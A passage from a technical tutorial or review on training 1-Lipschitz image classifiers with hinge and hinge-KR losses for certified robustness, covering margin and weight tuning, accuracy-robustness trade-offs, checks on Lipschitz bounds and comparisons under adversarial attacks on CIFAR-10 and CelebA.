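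Confusing the conventions can ruin training. Passing 0.98 to the TensorFlow loss makes the hinge term 50 times weaker than intended. In the earlier four-point example, a hinge weight below 1 still led to 40% errors. Passing 50 to the PyTorch formula is worse, because 1 − α becomes −49 and the KR term changes sign. Unless the code rejects the value, training then reduces the difference between the class means. DEEL's more recent documentation for the TensorFlow library describes α only as a "regularization factor" and gives no range. Logging the KR term, the hinge loss and the total for one batch can show which formula the installed version uses.

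One can also smooth L_margin, so that its gradient doesn't jump from one rival to another when their scores cross. This means replacing the highest wrong score with

T·log Σ_{i≠t} exp(f_i/T),

where the temperature T controls the smoothing. The documented TensorFlow losses include a cross-entropy with adjustable temperature but no smoothed hinge-KR loss.

The smoothed value is never below the highest wrong score and exceeds it by at most T·log(K − 1). The smoothed margin is therefore never larger than R, and zero hinge loss still guarantees a prediction margin of at least m. For the scores (0.90, 0.75, 0.30), T = 0.1 changes the loss only from 0.35 to 0.36, and 99% of the downward push on the wrong scores still goes to the highest one. At T = 1, that share drops to 61% and the loss rises to 5.8, because the smoothed margin is −0.34 even though the prediction is correct. The temperature T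 therefore has to be small compared with m, especially when there are many classes.

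## Choosing the margin and the hinge weight

The margin parameter m and the hinge weight α determine where a trained network falls between two extremes. One is the most accurate classifier, with the largest certificates its accuracy allows. The other is the KR solution, which has the highest mean certifiable robustness but may misclassify many examples. The right values depend on the radius the certificates have to reach, the distances between the classes and the amount of training data.

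### The two ends of the trade-off

At the accurate end, the classifier's output is the signed distance to the boundary of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error. Béthune and colleagues show that no equally accurate classifier has a larger minimum certificate, but one can have a larger average. Suppose 90% of the examples are at 1 with label +1 and 10% are at −1 with label −1. A boundary at 0 gives every example a certificate of 1. Moving the boundary to −0.9 causes no errors and raises the average certificate to 1.72, but it reduces the negative examples' certificates to 0.1.

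Nobody can construct this function for real data because the Bayes classifier is unknown, but training can match its smallest certificate on the training set. If the closest two training examples of opposite classes are a distance d apart, hinge-KR training with m = d/2 and a large enough α gives every training example a certificate of at least d/2, which is the largest certificate that the closest two can both have.

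In the four-point problem, the accurate end is the alternating function, which is the signed distance to boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The KR end is the centred function, which misclassifies 40% of the examples.

A similar tension appears in ordinary training. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, Wu and Yu (2019) trained logistic regression to distinguish MNIST zeros from ones. During training, the smallest distance from any example to the boundary rose while the average distance fell, and both trends continued after the training error reached zero. Wu and Yu don't claim that increasing the smallest distance always conflicts with increasing the average, and on a symmetric dataset it need not.

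With the hinge loss alone, raising the margin m moves the network from a more accurate solution towards the KR solution. With the hinge-KR loss, m determines the more accurate solution, and changing the hinge weight α moves the network between that solution and the KR solution. If m is much too large, the two solutions are nearly the same, so tuning α has little effect.

Moving towards the KR end can hurt small groups of examples most. Béthune and colleagues show this with cross-entropy on toy data, where each class has a large cluster with 90% of the mass and a small one with 10%. The network fitted both clusters at high temperatures, but at low temperatures, where cross-entropy behaves like the KR term, it fitted only the large ones, as if the small ones were noise. Anyone tuning for robustness should therefore check accuracy for each class and any known subgroup, as well as overall accuracy.

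### The CIFAR-10 sweep

Béthune and colleagues mapped the trade-off on real images by training the same small convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 many times, with cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the hinge-KR loss. The network has eight convolutional layers and 0.4 million parameters. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with random flips, crops and colour changes to the training images. They varied the temperature τ for cross-entropy, the margin m for the hinge loss, and α for the hinge-KR loss, where they fixed m at 20. They then plotted each network's validation accuracy against its certified accuracy at a radius of 36.

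Those values of m and ε look large because the pixel values ranged from 0 to 256 instead of 0 to 1. On the usual scale, the radius is about 0.14 and m is about 0.08. Even under the more demanding one-against-rest loss, the largest radius that m = 20 can guarantee is 28, so an example can satisfy the hinge term and still miss the target of 36. Any further increase has to come from the KR term.

The results form a Pareto front, a curve along which a network can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. Changing the parameters of each loss moves the network along this curve. At the accurate end, a network with a well-chosen temperature or margin reached 88.2% validation accuracy without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. In a separate temperature experiment, Béthune and colleagues reached at most 62.8%. The network in that experiment had four times as many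 parameters, but they trained it without data augmentation, at a much lower learning rate, and with temperatures no higher than 8 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

The 88.2% is good evidence that a network can satisfy the slope constraint and still be accurate, but not that the same network has useful certificates, since certified accuracy is lowest at the accurate end of a front. The shape of the front also depends on the measure of robustness. Béthune and colleagues drew two more versions, one with the average certificate and one with mean certifiable robustness. The curves differ, but both show a trade-off.

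One training run each is not enough to compare two architectures or methods. Each run gives a single point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and the method with the higher certified accuracy may be further toward robustness on the same Pareto front.

### A tuning procedure

The first step is to fix the target radius ε and the scale of the inputs. Multiplying every pixel value by 255 requires multiplying m by 255 and dividing the temperature τ of a cross-entropy loss by 255, while α stays the same. The default τ = 1 on pixels from 0 to 255 is therefore equivalent to τ = 255 on pixels from 0 to 1.

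The next step is to compute the Euclidean distance from each training example to the nearest example of another class. Two examples of different classes less than 2ε apart can't both be classified correctly with a certified radius of ε. If many examples have such a neighbour, the target ε is too large for this dataset, whatever the loss. The full distribution of distances is more informative than the minimum, because one mislabeled duplicate can bring the minimum to zero.

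The starting value of m is the one at which zero hinge loss guarantees the radius ε. This value depends on the loss and on how the last layer is normalised. The numbers in the table are for ε = 36/255 and pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Loss | Whole score vector 1-Lipschitz | Each score 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| Binary hinge or hinge-KR, one score | ε = 0.141 | ε = 0.141 |
| L_top, L_sum or L_margin | √2·ε = 0.200 | 2ε = 0.282 |
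| L_rest | ε/√2 = 0.100 | ε = 0.141 |

This margin is only a starting point. Li and colleagues used a margin about three and a half times the one their evaluation radius required, while in Su and colleagues' paraunitary sweep a much smaller margin did best under attack. A reasonable grid runs from half the starting value to four times it, doubling at each step. For α, published experiments have used values from 10 to 256, so a grid of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 covers that range and extends below it. Testing every combination of margin and α takes 20 runs.

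The learning rate may need to change as well. Béthune and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 at small τ and α to 0.001 at large values, reasoning that these parameters change the size of the gradient. That explanation is probably incomplete, because they used the Adam optimiser, which already corrects for a constant change in gradient size. Trying two or three learning rates at each end of the grid is safer than relying on a formula.

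A full grid search may be unnecessary. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, Béthune and colleagues trained twelve networks with cross-entropy for 200 epochs at a fixed temperature, then gradually doubled or halved the temperature over another 200. One network that went from τ = 1 to 2 and another that went from 4 to 2 finished with validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2% and made the same prediction on 93.5% of the validation images. The final temperature seemed to determine the result, so a single run that changes the temperature slowly could trace much of the front. Some networks at the highest temperatures needed more epochs to catch up. The same method should work for m and α, but the experiment tested only τ.

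Once the runs are finished, one can plot clean accuracy against certified accuracy at ε on validation data and discard every network that another one beats on both. Béthune and colleagues, for example, tested six temperatures τ on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 36/255, τ = 2 beats 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on both measures, which leaves 2, 4 and 8. Going from 8 to 4 lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and raises certified accuracy by 12.1 points. Going from 4 to 2 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.2 points and raises certified accuracy by only 1.7, so most people would choose 4. But a sensible setting for one radius can be poor for another. At 108/255, τ = 4 has a certified accuracy of only 13.1%, and no other network beats τ = 1 or τ = 0.5 on both measures, so those two also remain.

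If the application requires a minimum accuracy, the best choice is the network with the highest certified accuracy among those that meet it. The best of 20 results is partly due to luck, so it helps to retrain the top settings with new random seeds and to measure the final choice only once, on separate test data.

### Choosing without a target radius

When no radius has been specified, *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the network whose probabilities are calibrated, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Networks are usually calibrated by temperature scaling, which divides all their scores by a number T after training. This can't improve the certificates, because it divides both the Lipschitz constant and the gap between scores by T. A network trained with the wrong settings therefore needs retraining.

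LiST changes the Lipschitz constant L during training instead. After each epoch, it finds the best T on held-out data and divides L by it, which tightens the constraint if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident. L settled at the same final value from four starting values, but that final value is hard to predict. In one experiment, networks trained with L near 32 were the best calibrated, although the scores of a trained 1-Lipschitz network needed multiplying by only 1.85.

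Chiron and colleagues use cross-entropy with an offset subtracted from the true class's score, which plays the same role as m. Changing the offset moves the network along the trade-off while it stays calibrated. This is an attractive default for cross-entropy, but calibration isn't defined in terms of a radius, so we have no reason to expect the calibrated network to have the highest certified accuracy at the radius of interest. Calibration also requires probabilities, which the hinge and hinge-KR losses don't provide.

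### Signs of a bad setting

Histograms of the prediction margins, along with the separate values of the KR term and the hinge loss, usually reveal what went wrong.

| Problem | Signs | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| m too large | Many margins near zero or below; the hinge loss stays high even when α rises | Lower m |
| m too small | Good accuracy but few certificates at ε; margins cluster just above m | Raise m, or lower α |
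| α too small | High KR value, overlapping class scores, errors with large certificates | Raise α |
| Overfitting | Certified accuracy much higher on training data than on validation data | Add data or augmentation; try a larger m |

If m is more than half the distance between two classes, some examples must fall short of the margin. As m approaches the full distance, the scores of these examples can fall to zero, as the middle points' scores did in the four-point example at m = 1.

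Setting the hinge weight α too high is easier to overlook than setting it too low, because the accuracy looks fine. The KR term rewards margins beyond m, but a very large α makes it too weak to affect training much.

Too small an α and too large an m can both produce overlapping scores and many errors. Training again with α ten times larger helps distinguish the two causes. If the errors mostly disappear, α was too small. If they don't, the next step is to try a smaller m. If neither change helps and the training hinge loss stays high, the problem may be the network itself, for instance because its layers can't reach slope 1.

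### Performance on new examples

A margin on the training set is useful only if it carries over to new data. Béthune and colleagues prove that on a bounded domain, the lowest training loss a 1-Lipschitz function can reach converges to the lowest expected loss as the training set grows. The proof requires the loss to be Lipschitz in the score. The hinge loss is, with constant 1, and so is the per-example hinge-KR loss, with constant 1 + α. Unconstrained networks have no such guarantee, because for any finite training set, some unconstrained network has a training loss close to zero and an arbitrarily high expected loss.

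The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it concerns the loss rather than the error rate. The margin links the two, because a misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least m. The test error is therefore at most the average test hinge loss divided by m. A hinge loss that is 0.01 higher on test data than on training data raises this bound by 10 percentage points at m = 0.1 but by 2 points at m = 0.5.

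The amount of data needed has to be found by experiment. Béthune and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 temperature experiment on subsets of the training set. The table shows which of the six temperatures was best for each purpose.

| Share of training set | Most accurate τ | Accuracy | Best τ for certificates at 36/255 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 62.8% | 2 | 44.6% |
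| 50% | 8 | 59.6% | 2 | 43.9% |
| 25% | 4 | 57.0% | 1 | 42.1% |
| 10% | 4 | 50.5% | 1 | 39.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 45.6% | 0.5 | 36.3% |
| 2% | 2 | 38.6% | 1 | 31.3% |

With less data, the best temperature is lower for both purposes, although some of the differences are tiny. Since a low temperature acts like a large margin, this suggests that larger margins work better on small datasets. Settings tuned on a small sample to save time may therefore make the margin too large for the full dataset.

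A second theorem limits how much a 1-Lipschitz classifier can memorise if it abstains whenever its score is smaller in magnitude than m. The theorem bounds the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that such classifiers can label in every possible way. A point with a score of at least m and a point with a score of at most −m must be at least 2m apart. The VC dimension is therefore the largest number of points that fit in the domain with every pair at least 2m apart. For n-dimensional inputs, this number grows as (1/m)ⁿ, regardless of the network's size.

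Béthune and colleagues bound the VC dimension of 1-Lipschitz classifiers with margin m between (1/m)ⁿ and (3/m)ⁿ times the ratio of the domain's volume to the unit ball's. Those bounds apply to points that are m apart. For points 2m apart, they become (1/(2m))ⁿ and (3/(2m))ⁿ times the same ratio. They conclude that, with an appropriate m, a network can be as large as one wants without risk of overfitting.

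For images, though, the appropriate m would be impractically large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the training set has 50,000 images. At m = 0.141, the usual target radius, even the corrected lower bound exceeds 10 to the power of 5,000. It falls to 50,000 only when m is about 6.7, nearly 50 times that radius.

The number is so large because the theorem covers every possible combination of pixel values, and almost all of these look like noise. Restricting the theorem to real images would reduce the number enormously, but perhaps not enough. In the random-label experiment, a 1-Lipschitz network memorised CIFAR-100 images and was robust at 36/255 on 91% of them, so a margin of that size doesn't prevent memorisation. The theorem gives a reason why a larger m should help on new data, but the value of m has to be chosen using validation data.

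### Is the trade-off inherent?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classification does not inherently require a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. In four datasets, they used the maximum norm to measure the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training images | Usual attack size |
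|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

After they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, every distance between classes was more than twice the usual attack size. They then prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct on every example under any perturbation up to r. For two classes, the proof rescales the function that achieved zero hinge loss on separated classes, which is half the difference between the distances to the two classes. An ideal 1-Lipschitz classifier would therefore have perfect certified accuracy at r.

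Tsipras and colleagues described a distribution on which every highly accurate classifier is easy to attack. Yang and colleagues reply that its classes overlap, unlike those in the image datasets they measured.

The maximum-norm distances don't directly show whether classes are far enough apart for Euclidean certificates. A Euclidean distance is never smaller than the maximum-norm distance, so CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, but a radius of 36/255 requires a separation of twice that radius, or 0.282. The true Euclidean distances are probably much larger, because two photographs usually differ in many pixels.

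A more serious objection is that the proof requires the distance to every image a class could contain, but the training set contains only a sample of them. Randomly labeled images are also separated if no two are identical, but it's impossible to learn to predict random labels on new images. Separation therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but it doesn't show that we can find one from the available data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

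Their experiments suggest that the difficulty is mostly one of generalisation. They trained unconstrained networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD at size 0.031. Ordinary training gave 93.8% test accuracy, which fell to 0% under attack. TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output near each example, reached 98.9% accuracy on the training images and about 91% when they were attacked, so accuracy and robustness conflicted little on the training set. On test images, it reached 84.5% and 48.6% respectively. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised test accuracy under attack to 52.3% without reducing clean accuracy. These results cover only one attack and do not certify robustness, but they make it hard to attribute the whole trade-off to the labels.

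Robustness generalises less well than accuracy partly because fewer classifiers are robust than accurate. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) makes this point for linear classifiers. For example, in one dimension, if the negative class lies below −1 and the positive class above 1, any threshold between −1 and 1 makes no errors. For robustness at radius 0.9, the threshold must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and at radius 1 it must be 0. A small sample can easily be enough to find an accurate threshold but not a robust one.

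Whether the trade-off is inherent also depends on the radius. An ideal classifier can be both accurate and robust at radii below half the distance between the classes, but at larger radii the two goals conflict for some examples. In the four-point problem, any classifier that is robust at radius 1.5 on the points at 0 and 3 must misclassify the points at 1 and 2, because each lies within 1.5 of a robust point of the other class. Béthune and colleagues take the compatible view that robustness can increase up to a point without reducing training accuracy, but that further increases reduce accuracy.

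At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the trade-off probably comes mostly from limited data and limited networks. If so, better training and architectures should improve both measures at once. There is some evidence that they do. When Béthune and colleagues widened their Fashion-MNIST networks, the whole front moved towards higher accuracy and mean certifiable robustness.

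## Judging the results: accuracy, certificates and attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on examples where the tested attack failed.

A report on a trained network should therefore give its clean accuracy, then its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack at the same radii. A narrow gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack means that the certificates are nearly tight and the attack is nearly as strong as possible. A wide gap could come from loose certificates, weak attacks or both. Running several attacks and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than the strongest single attack. The report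 should cover several radii because the best setting at 36/255 is often not the best at 108/255. It should also state the range of the pixel values and the divisor that turns a score gap into a radius.

### Checking the Lipschitz bound

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if the Lipschitz constant behind it is correct. If a network's true constant is 1.5 but the certificates are computed with a constant of 1, every certified radius can be 50% too large. Small errors in each layer can cause an error this large because the layers' constants multiply. If power iteration stops 2% short of the largest singular value in each of 20 layers, the network's constant can be as high as 1/0.98²⁰, or about 1.5.

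Brau and colleagues point out that Gram iteration avoids the problem because it bounds the largest singular value from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than that value. Each round multiplies the matrix by its transpose, which squares the singular values. The largest one therefore increasingly dominates the norm, and taking the 2^t-th root of the norm after t rounds gives a tighter bound. For a 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix, whose largest singular value is 1, the bound starts at 22.6 and falls to 1.05 after six rounds and 1.003 after ten.

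A layer that also goes through the Björck iteration is safer than one that relies on power iteration alone. A Björck step maps each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, which is at most 1 in magnitude for s between 0 and 2. So even if power iteration estimates the largest singular value at only half its true value, a single step brings the layer back within the limit of 1. Stopping the Björck iteration early leaves some singular values below 1, which reduces the slope but doesn't invalidate the certificates.

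Convolutions need an extra correction. A k × k filter uses each pixel in up to k² positions, so the layer's Lipschitz constant can be k times the largest singular value of its filter matrix. Pixels near the border appear in fewer positions, so Serrurier and colleagues divide by a smaller factor, based on the average number of uses. For 3 × 3 filters on a square image w pixels wide, their factor is 3 − 2/w instead of 3. They acknowledge that this factor can be too small to guarantee a strict upper bound, for instance when the large values lie in the centre of the image, but report that it works very well in practice.

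A simple layer with nine filters, each copying a different pixel of the 3 × 3 patch, breaks the bound. Its filter matrix is the identity, whose largest singular value is 1. An image with one bright pixel in the middle produces nine copies of that pixel, so the output's norm is three times the input's. On an 8 × 8 image, dividing by the average-based factor of 2.75 leaves a Lipschitz constant of 1.09.

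The possible error grows with depth. In the CIFAR-10 network of Serrurier and colleagues, with two convolutions each at widths 32, 16 and 8, the Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.35. In their CelebA network, which has 15 convolutions on images that shrink to a width of 4, it could reach about 2.7. The true constants are probably much closer to 1, since one input direction would have to trigger the worst case in every layer, but a guarantee has to cover that case. Dividing every radius by the product of these excess factors restores the guarantee without retraining, assuming the other layers are 1-Lipschitz.

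Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, bound such an error instead. Their layer, SOC, uses the fact that the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix J (one that equals minus its transpose) is orthogonal. The exponential is an infinite series, and they prove that stopping after k terms leaves an error of at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!. The largest ‖J‖ they measured was below 1.8, so 12 terms leave an error of at most 0.0000024 per layer, and the Lipschitz constant over 40 layers stays below 1.0001. The layer's design limits ‖J‖ to 2.1, and at that value the constant is still about 1.0006.

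Training uses only six terms, to save time. With ‖J‖ = 1.8, the error bound is 4.7% per layer, which compounds to a factor of more than six over 40 layers. Certificates computed with the training settings would carry no useful guarantee, even though the network's accuracy might look the same.

Software errors can be worse than any approximation. Tobler and colleagues found errors in GloRo's reference code, and Brau and colleagues give an example. The code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded on an even larger share. Rounding also matters, because the recent architecture LipNeXt uses reduced numerical precision to maintain its constraint with less computation, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

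Attacks are an easy way to look for such errors. One can attack each test image with perturbations limited to just under its certified radius. A single success proves that the bound or the code is wrong. If no attack succeeds, the certificates may still be wrong, but a gross error like the one in GloRo's code would probably have shown up.

### Attacks on hinge and hinge-KR networks

Serrurier and colleagues tested hinge-KR networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of CelebA face photographs, where the task was to detect eyeglasses. They used α = 50 and m = 1 on all three datasets, and also tried m = 2.12 on MNIST to match Li and colleagues. They compared these networks with adversarially trained networks, gradient norm preserving networks trained with the hinge loss or cross-entropy, and a 1-Lipschitz ReLU network trained with cross-entropy. On each dataset, all the networks had the same layout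 but differed in their weight normalisation, activations, pooling and loss.

The ReLU network did reasonably well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but failed to converge on CelebA, where the network is much deeper. This fits the earlier result that ReLU layers reduce slope, an effect that accumulates with depth.

Only the CelebA results are given in a table. The experiment uses 128 × 128 pixel colour images, with 16,914 for training and the same number for testing. The table shows percentage accuracy under three attacks. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, PGD takes many small steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem to find a small perturbation that changes the prediction.

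| Training | No attack | FGSM, size 2 | PGD, size 2 | Carlini–Wagner, size 2 | FGSM, size 5 | PGD, size 5 | Carlini–Wagner, size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 97.2 | 86.79 | 88.65 | 80.80 | 37.70 | 34.90 | 29.46 |
| Hinge-KR | 96.07 | 87.44 | 88.75 | 88.62 | 64.01 | 69.79 | 56.44 |
| Cross-entropy | 94.51 | 81.40 | 84.17 | 79.02 | 43.90 | 48.02 | 32.81 |
| Adversarial training | 98.04 | 90.52 | 81.98 | 32.14 | 82.96 | 61.35 | 13.17 |

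If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.023, or about 6 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A perturbation of size 2 changes each value by a little over 2 steps.

Testing with a single attack can be misleading, as the results for adversarial training show. Judged by FGSM alone at size 5, adversarial training is by far the most robust of the four methods, with 82.96% accuracy compared with 64.01% for hinge-KR. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack at the same size, its accuracy is 13.17%, the lowest of the four. Serrurier and colleagues say it does well against FGSM because it was designed for such attacks.

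Each attack gives an upper bound, so we compare the lowest figure at each size. At size 2 the bounds are 32% for adversarial training, 81% for the hinge loss, 79% for cross-entropy and 87% for hinge-KR. At size 5 they are 13%, 29%, 33% and 56%, in the same order. Hinge-KR has the highest bound at both sizes, but its clean accuracy is 1.1 percentage points lower than that of the hinge loss. Serrurier and colleagues used 500 test images for these attacks, so each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, and hinge-KR's lead at size 5 is far too large to be chance.

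Only 38% of the people in the images wear eyeglasses, so a classifier that always answers "no eyeglasses" is right 62% of the time, and no attack can change its answer. That is better than 56%, and at size 5 every network in the table has an upper bound below 62%. Hinge-KR degrades most slowly, but the results that matter in practice are those at size 2, where it is 25 points above the constant classifier.

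The margin makes the comparison with the hinge loss hard to interpret. With a single score, m = 1 sets a target radius of 1, but the attacks had sizes 2 and 5. The hinge loss doesn't reward robustness at those distances, whereas the KR term does. Serrurier and colleagues trained the CelebA hinge network with only this margin, and a margin of 2 or 5 might have closed much of the gap while lowering clean accuracy somewhat. The experiment shows that hinge-KR remains effective well beyond its margin, but it leaves open whether a well-tuned hinge loss would be worse.

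On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Serrurier and colleagues plot accuracy against attack size and report that hinge-KR beats the hinge loss at the same m. This comparison is uneven because their one-against-rest hinge-KR loss targets a gap of 2m, compared with m for the multiclass hinge loss. The closest match in their MNIST experiments is between hinge-KR with m = 1, which targets a gap of 2, and the hinge loss with m = 2.12. Cross-entropy is at a similar disadvantage if they ran it at only one temperature.

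The attacks may also have been too weak. PGD can repeat and correct the single step that FGSM takes, so a well-tuned PGD should leave accuracy no higher than FGSM does. But accuracy was higher under PGD in five of the table's eight comparisons, by almost 6 points for hinge-KR at size 5.

Serrurier and colleagues argue that different attacks on hinge-KR networks should give similar results. If the score falls in a straight line with slope 1 towards the boundary, more elaborate attacks can't improve on a single step along the gradient. The three figures at size 2 are consistent with this, as they all lie between 87% and 89%. At size 5 they range from 56% to 70%, so either the score seems to stop falling in a straight line at longer distances, or some of the attacks were poorly tuned.

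All these figures are upper bounds. The tables contain no certified accuracies, and any computed from these networks would need the correction for the convolution factor. The attacks don't use the Lipschitz constant, so the uncertainty about that factor doesn't affect them.

### Cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature

Several of the later methods that Brau and colleagues describe use neither the hinge nor the hinge-KR loss but some form of cross-entropy that builds in the target radius. The simplest is the one introduced earlier, which subtracts an offset m from the true class's score and has a temperature T. (This T divides the scores, so a high T acts like a low τ.)

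GloRo adds an "abstain" class instead. The abstain score is the highest score among the classes other than the predicted one, plus √2·L·ε. Ordinary cross-entropy then trains all the classes together, and an example is certified at radius ε exactly when the abstain class doesn't have the highest score. Take the scores (0.90, 0.75, 0.30) again, with L = 1 and ε = 36/255. The abstain class scores 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.95, which is higher than 0.90, so the example isn't certified at that radius, consistent with its certified radius of 0.106. EMMA, a later variant, makes the offset depend on which competing class is closest, so that training doesn't require the full radius against classes that are unlikely to overtake the predicted one.

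These losses are closer to the margin losses than their names suggest. As T goes to zero, cross-entropy with an offset becomes the hinge loss L_top. As T grows large, it approaches a constant plus

(1/K)·Σ_{i≠t} (m − (y_t − y_i)),

where K is the number of classes. This is linear in the scores, and minimising it maximises the average gap between the true class and the others, much as the KR term does. Raising T therefore moves a network from the hinge loss towards a KR-like objective, which helps to explain why high temperatures favour large radii.

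Hinge-KR also moves between the same two extremes, but differs in how much gradient an example still receives after it passes the margin. In the per-example form with α = 10, that gradient is 1/11, or 9%, of its size inside the margin, however far past the margin the example is. With cross-entropy at T = 0.05 and one relevant rival, the gradient is 12% of its maximum at 0.1 past the margin and 0.03% at 0.4. A constant gradient should help at large radii, while a fading one should leave more of the limited slope for examples that still need it. These predictions come from the formulas, and whether they hold on real images depends on how much the examples compete for slope.

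### What changing only the loss does

Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, tested a related change to the loss while keeping the network fixed. They start from cross-entropy and subtract a reward for the certificate:

cross-entropy − γ·max(0, R/√2),

where R is the prediction margin. (They give γ as 0.5 in the description of the set-up and 0.1 with the results.) Like the KR term, the reward continues at the same strength however large the margin becomes. Unlike the KR term, it is zero for misclassified examples.

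They first tried the reward without the maximum, which amounts to adding a multiclass KR term to cross-entropy. They report, without giving figures, that this version penalised misclassified examples too heavily and left the correct ones with small certificates. This is a reason for caution about adding a KR term to cross-entropy, but it applies less to hinge-KR with a large α, where the hinge term already has the most influence on misclassified examples.

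Singla and colleagues trained networks of eight depths, from 5 to 40 convolutional layers, and added their changes one at a time. The first change, used only for CIFAR-100, replaces the orthogonal last layer with one whose rows have unit length. Dividing each score gap by the distance between the two classes' rows then gives the certificate derived earlier for such layers. The second change replaces MaxMin with a Householder activation, which reflects a pair of values across a line whose angle the network learns; MaxMin is the special case where the angle is fixed. The last change adds the reward. The table gives the average effect of each step over the eight depths, in percentage points.

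| Dataset | Change | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Householder activation | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate reward | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +4.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last-layer change | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Householder activation | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Certificate reward | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.3 |

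On CIFAR-10, the reward makes little difference at a radius of 36/255 but gives the largest improvement at 108/255. The small gain at 36/255 is probably real, since certified accuracy rose at all eight depths, but a comparison at that radius alone would have missed most of the loss's effect.

The new activation and the last-layer change improve both clean accuracy and certificates. The reward improves certificates but lowers clean accuracy somewhat, as does lowering τ or raising m. Singla and colleagues compared the reward with cross-entropy at one setting. Béthune and colleagues gained 11 points at 108/255 just by halving τ from 8 to 4, so the reward may have moved the networks along the existing trade-off without improving it. Testing this would require a comparison with a tuned temperature.

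The paper's main result is a gain of 5.81 points at 108/255 for the 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 4.37 points coming from the loss and 1.44 from the activation.

### Gains from layers, data and size

Changing the convolution can matter more than changing the loss. Singla and Feizi trained the same eight layouts with their own convolution, SOC, and with BCOP, the orthogonal convolution of Li and colleagues. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for four of them.

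| Convolutional layers | BCOP, clean | SOC, clean | BCOP, certified at 36/255 | SOC, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.35% | 75.78% | 58.01% | 59.16% |
| 10 | 74.47% | 76.48% | 58.48% | 60.82% |
| 20 | 69.84% | 76.43% | 52.10% | 61.92% |
| 40 | 60.17% | 71.63% | 38.87% | 54.36% |

At each method's best depth, 10 layers for BCOP and 20 for SOC, SOC leads by 3.4 points in certified accuracy. Its lead is more than 15 points at 40 layers, but that overstates the practical benefit, because nobody would choose a 40-layer BCOP network when a 10-layer one does far better. Part of the 3.4-point lead may come from weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which Singla and Feizi used with SOC but not with BCOP because they had found that it hurt BCOP.

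More training data has a similar or larger effect. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy, according to Brau and colleagues. At that rate, quadrupling the data would add more than any change of loss did in the experiments by Singla and colleagues. Brau and colleagues also report gains of up to 8 points from adding images made by generative models.

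Recent records for certified accuracy are hard to use as evidence about losses. Lai and colleagues (2025) introduced the logit annealing loss along with a new orthogonal layer, and they also benefited from generated images. LipNeXt (2026) uses generated images, networks of up to billions of parameters, and a new way of keeping weights orthogonal during training. When such a network beats an older one trained with the hinge or hinge-KR loss, the difference in certified accuracy comes from all these changes together.

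One also cannot rank certified networks against the best results under attack. According to Brau and colleagues, the strongest such result on CIFAR-10 is 74% robust accuracy, from adversarial training on 300 million generated images. That figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy with no certificate, and the training used far more data than most certified networks have had.

Isolating the effect of the loss would require holding the architecture, data, augmentation and training time fixed, tuning each loss over its own parameters, and comparing the trade-off curves at several radii with repeated runs. The CIFAR-10 sweep by Béthune and colleagues comes close, with three losses on one architecture. But its cross-entropy had a temperature and no offset, and its hinge-KR networks all had the same margin, so it does not show how a fully tuned hinge-KR loss compares with the cross-entropy variants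 now in use.

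## Using hinge-KR networks for explanations and anomaly detection

At the optimum of the hinge-KR loss, the score has slope 1 along the transport routes between the classes, so its gradient with respect to the input shows how an example would have to change to join the other class. Researchers have used this gradient to explain the networks' decisions, and the score, which approximates a distance, to detect anomalies.

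### The gradient as a direction of transport

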